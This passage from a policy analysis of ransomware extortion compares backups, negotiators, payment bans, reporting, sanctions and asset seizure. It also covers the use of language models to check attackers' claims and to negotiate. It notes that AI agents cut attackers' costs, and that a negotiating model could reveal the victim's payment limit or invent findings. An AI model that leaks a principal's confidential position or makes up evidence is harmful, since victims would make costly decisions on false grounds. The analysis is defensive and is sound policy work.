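Publicising gangs' broken promises could reduce payments. In the game that Zhang and colleagues analyse, when an attacker has no way to build a reputation, the only stable outcome is that the victim refuses to pay and the attacker destroys the data. But a complete public record of how gangs behave would also identify the ones that keep their word, and those gangs could charge more. Police and responders can avoid this by publishing only the broken promises.

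### Checking claims and reading leaks with AI

A victim needs to know what data the attacker has before it can decide how much, if anything, to pay to keep that data private. Veeam warns that attackers exaggerate how much they took, recycle data from old leaks and pretend to be other gangs. In 2025 the FBI warned of scammers who sent executives extortion letters in the name of the BianLian gang. Nick Harris of Assured, a British cyber-insurance company, told Infosecurity Magazine that some attackers claim to have stolen data when they have taken nothing. Even a genuine list of files may show only that someone recorded the file names, not that they copied the files.

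A victim could use a language model to do much of the work of checking what an attacker claims to have stolen, by comparing the attacker's samples and claims with company files, earlier leaks and network records. If an attacker claims to have taken 1.3 terabytes but the records show only 200 gigabytes leaving the network, the claim is probably inflated, unless the attacker compressed the files or some records are missing.

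Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, recommends that executives ask what they have verified, what the attacker is claiming, what they are assuming and what would change their decision. A model could update those answers as evidence arrives, provided it links each one to a document that a person can open. Without those links, it might replace the attacker's false claims with false claims of its own.

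Even a low error rate matters when a victim uses a model to work out whose details are in a large leak. A model that found 98% of the people in a leak of 32,000 patients' records would miss 640 of them. Reviewers can estimate how much the model missed by reading a random sample of the files it marked as harmless. If they read 300 and find no personal data, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those files contain any, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 300). Among a million files, that could still leave almost 10,000 with personal data, so a very large leak needs a larger sample.

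Knowing what the attacker took makes refusing to pay easier, but some victims refuse without knowing. In CL0P's 2025 campaign against users of Oracle's business software, victims generally couldn't reconstruct what the gang had stolen. Veeam says the campaign should have been lucrative but that companies no longer believed the promise to delete data.

### Negotiators, human and automated

GuidePoint Security argues that trained negotiators matter more when gangs use AI, because they know how particular gangs behave and can tell a routine bluff from a real threat. That knowledge is less useful against a new operation. A negotiator can still prolong the talks, which is no less valuable when the attacker is automated. According to Veeam, nobody knows in the first 48 hours what the victim has permanently lost, and other ways to recover often emerge as talks continue.

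Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, that quick agreement saves a victim from mounting losses while its systems are down. Their argument fits a company with no backups that is losing money every day, but it is much weaker for data-only extortion, where the company can usually keep operating and has little to gain from hurrying. A model that replied for the victim within seconds could lose the advantage of delay, especially against another model, and the two might settle before investigators had checked any claims.

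A model that negotiates for the victim could also reveal the victim's limit, as some models often did in Liu's bargaining tests. The simplest protection is never to tell the model the limit. The model can still summarise the chat, point out contradictions and draft a reply based on an offer managers have already approved, but a person decides whether to send it.

Zhang and colleagues designed a bargaining program that would protect the victim's payment limit better than instructing a language model to keep it secret. The program uses secure two-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets the two sides' computers work out a price from scrambled inputs. If there is no deal, the attacker learns nothing about what the data is worth to the victim. But the attacker has to agree to use the program, and it doesn't help a company decide whether paying is wise.

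#### When the negotiator helps the gang

People can also leak a victim's payment limit. Angelo Martino negotiated for victims at DigitalMint, an American incident-response company, while secretly selling their negotiating positions to the BlackCat ransomware gang. The Justice Department's *Land O'Lakes Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* says he did this to five clients, beginning in April 2023. They paid a combined $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. Some would have paid something anyway, so the leaks cost them less than that total.

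Martino also attacked companies himself, with another DigitalMint negotiator and an employee of the security firm Sygnia. The three gave BlackCat's administrators 20% of their ransoms and extorted about $1.2 million from one victim. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. A court sentenced his two accomplices to four years each in April 2026 and Martino to 70 months in July.

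DigitalMint now requires its negotiators to use platforms that it can log and audit, and one of its founders oversees every case, according to The Record's *Ryuk operator pleads guilty; Blackcat/AlphV conspirator gets nearly 6-year sentence*. Logs should deter some misconduct, but they can't record a message that a negotiator sends from a private phone. A client can protect itself better by not telling a human negotiator the most it will pay and by approving one offer at a time, as it would with a model. The negotiator would be less free to plan ahead, but would also have much less confidential information to sell.

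### Banning payments

Britain is close to banning ransom payments by public bodies. In January 2025 the Home Office consulted on three measures: a ban on payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, a system for preventing other payments, and compulsory reporting of attacks. Quinn reports in *UK Gov To Crack Down on Ransomware Payouts* that 72% of respondents supported the ban.

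On 3 December 2026 the UK government said it would go ahead with the ban. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will cover schools, councils and hospitals, with details to follow in a National Cyber Action Plan later that month. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) says it will also cover operators of critical infrastructure. Parliament still has to pass the National Security Bill that will contain the ban.

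Some American states already have bans. North Carolina prohibited payments by state agencies and local governments in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. North Carolina's law also forbids those bodies to communicate with the attacker, so they can't ask for proof or stall. The law refers to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, so it may not apply to data-only extortion. Florida's law also covers demands for payment to prevent publication.

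Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that criminals attack for money and will stop attacking victims who can't pay. Public bodies are an obvious place to start because they pay often. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 72% of local and state government organisations paid, the highest share of any sector. But nobody has shown that a ban deters attackers. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* points out that the British government's assumption that it will is untested, even though many central government departments are already barred from paying.

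Automation makes it harder to deter attacks by banning payments. Suppose a ban cuts the share of schools that pay from 20% to 1%, and the average payment is $100,000. The expected income from attacking a school falls from $20,000 to $1,000. A gang that spends $2,000 on labor for each attack would lose money and turn to other victims. An operator who buys access for $439 and runs an agent for $25 would still make more than $500 per school. To make those attacks unprofitable, the ban would have to push the payment rate below about 0.5%. An agent that scans thousands of systems for weaknesses may also not check whether its victim is allowed to pay.

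Human gangs have to choose where to spend their time, so they would probably move to targets the ban doesn't cover, while automated attackers might go on attacking everyone. Hospitals, schools and public services made up only 29% of the attacks in Coveware's data for the first quarter of 2026, so even a similar ban in every country would leave most victims free to pay, unless it defined critical infrastructure very broadly.

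Some victims would still pay in secret. A hospital banned from paying might rely on a private supplier to pay instead, and Veeam has already seen large companies help fund ransoms for smaller firms that hold their data. In 2025 the British government was still deciding how the ban would treat supply chains, according to Mondaq. An attacker who received an illegal payment could also threaten to reveal it.

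The most serious objection to a ban is that it could ruin a victim that has no other way to recover, or leave a hospital without working systems for longer. Veeam cites research that found death rates rose by 35–41% when ransomware hit hospitals. Paying would not prevent all of that harm, since recovery takes days even with a key, but a hospital with no usable backup might never recover some records without the key. Governments can answer much of this objection by paying for tested backups before a ban begins, since a ban without them would hurt the least prepared public bodies.

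### Reporting, sanctions and seizures

Compulsory reporting would provide some of the data that researchers now lack. Under the British plan, medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires reports only of payments. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million have had to report a ransom payment to the government within 72 hours of making it.

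The British design would be more useful for measuring payment rates, because it would count the victims who refuse as well as those who pay. Australia's reports can show how many covered businesses paid and how much, but not what share of victims paid. Both systems leave out the smallest firms, where cheap automated extortion would probably appear first. A short voluntary form on which small firms could submit the ransom note and payment address would help fill that gap. Governments could also ask every victim for the full timestamped chat, which would be better evidence of automated negotiation than a victim's impression that the attacker sounded like a machine.

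Britain has dropped a proposal that could have prevented more payments by requiring victims outside the ban to get a licence before paying. These victims will now only have to disclose a payment after making it, so officials will miss a chance to warn them that the gang is under sanctions or that a free decryption tool exists. In December 2023 the FBI offered such a tool to hundreds of BlackCat's victims, and the Justice Department says it saved them about $99 million in ransoms. If that estimate is based on the gang's demands, the gang lost less than that, because many victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower ransom.

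Sanctions make it illegal to pay particular people or groups. GuidePoint Security says sanctions have significantly limited LockBit's ability to make money from American victims, although the gang still accounted for 5% of the victims listed on leak sites in the second quarter of 2026. A gang can try to escape sanctions by changing its name, which an automated operation could do for every attack. But a new name has no reputation, so the attacker would lose some credibility. Sanctions may also stop some payments to groups that are not sanctioned, because victims can't be sure whom they are paying and fear breaking the law by accident.

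Investigators can trace and seize cryptocurrency after a victim pays, when even a highly automated operation usually needs a person to convert the money into cash or other assets. They seized $10 million in assets from Martino, including a food truck and a fishing boat. Since 2020, the Justice Department's computer-crime section has won court orders returning more than $350 million to victims. That is less than $60 million a year, or about 7% of the $820 million that Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs in 2025, and it includes money from other crimes. Seizures alone are therefore unlikely to make extortion unprofitable, but tracing can also lead the police to the person who cashes out.

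Professional negotiators make many of the payments, so governments could collect payment addresses from a fairly small number of negotiation firms instead of waiting for thousands of victims to report them. Investigators could then link payments from victims who don't know of one another, even if an agent had given each victim a different address and gang name.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Stage it weakens | Evidence | Main gap |
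|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable backups | Encryption, negotiation | Strong: Dutch police cases and Coveware's casework agree | Little effect on data-only extortion |
| Holding less data | Theft, profiling | Mostly reasoning | Companies must keep many sensitive records |
| Short-lived credentials | Access, theft | The Klue break-in | An agent can use a working login at once |
| Separate insurance and financial papers | Profiling, setting the demand | Gangs have used stolen policies | Attackers can guess from revenue |
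| Knowing what the attacker took | Negotiation | Insurers and responders report false claims | Network records may be incomplete |
| Trained negotiators | Negotiation | Responders' experience | Misconduct, and new attackers with no history |
| AI that checks claims and reads leaks | Profiling, negotiation | Indirect, from bargaining tests and slow manual reviews | Missed records and invented findings |
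| Publicising broken promises | Keeping or breaking the promise | LockBit, Klue and Resilience's claims | May help gangs that keep their word |
| Payment bans | Negotiation, collection | Deterrence untested | Hidden payments, harm to unprepared victims and displacement |
| Compulsory reporting | Collection, through tracing | Too new to judge | Leaves out the smallest victims |
| Sanctions | Collection | GuidePoint's assessment of LockBit | Gangs can change their names |
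| Tracing and seizure | Collection | Convictions and recovered money | Recovers a small share of ransoms |
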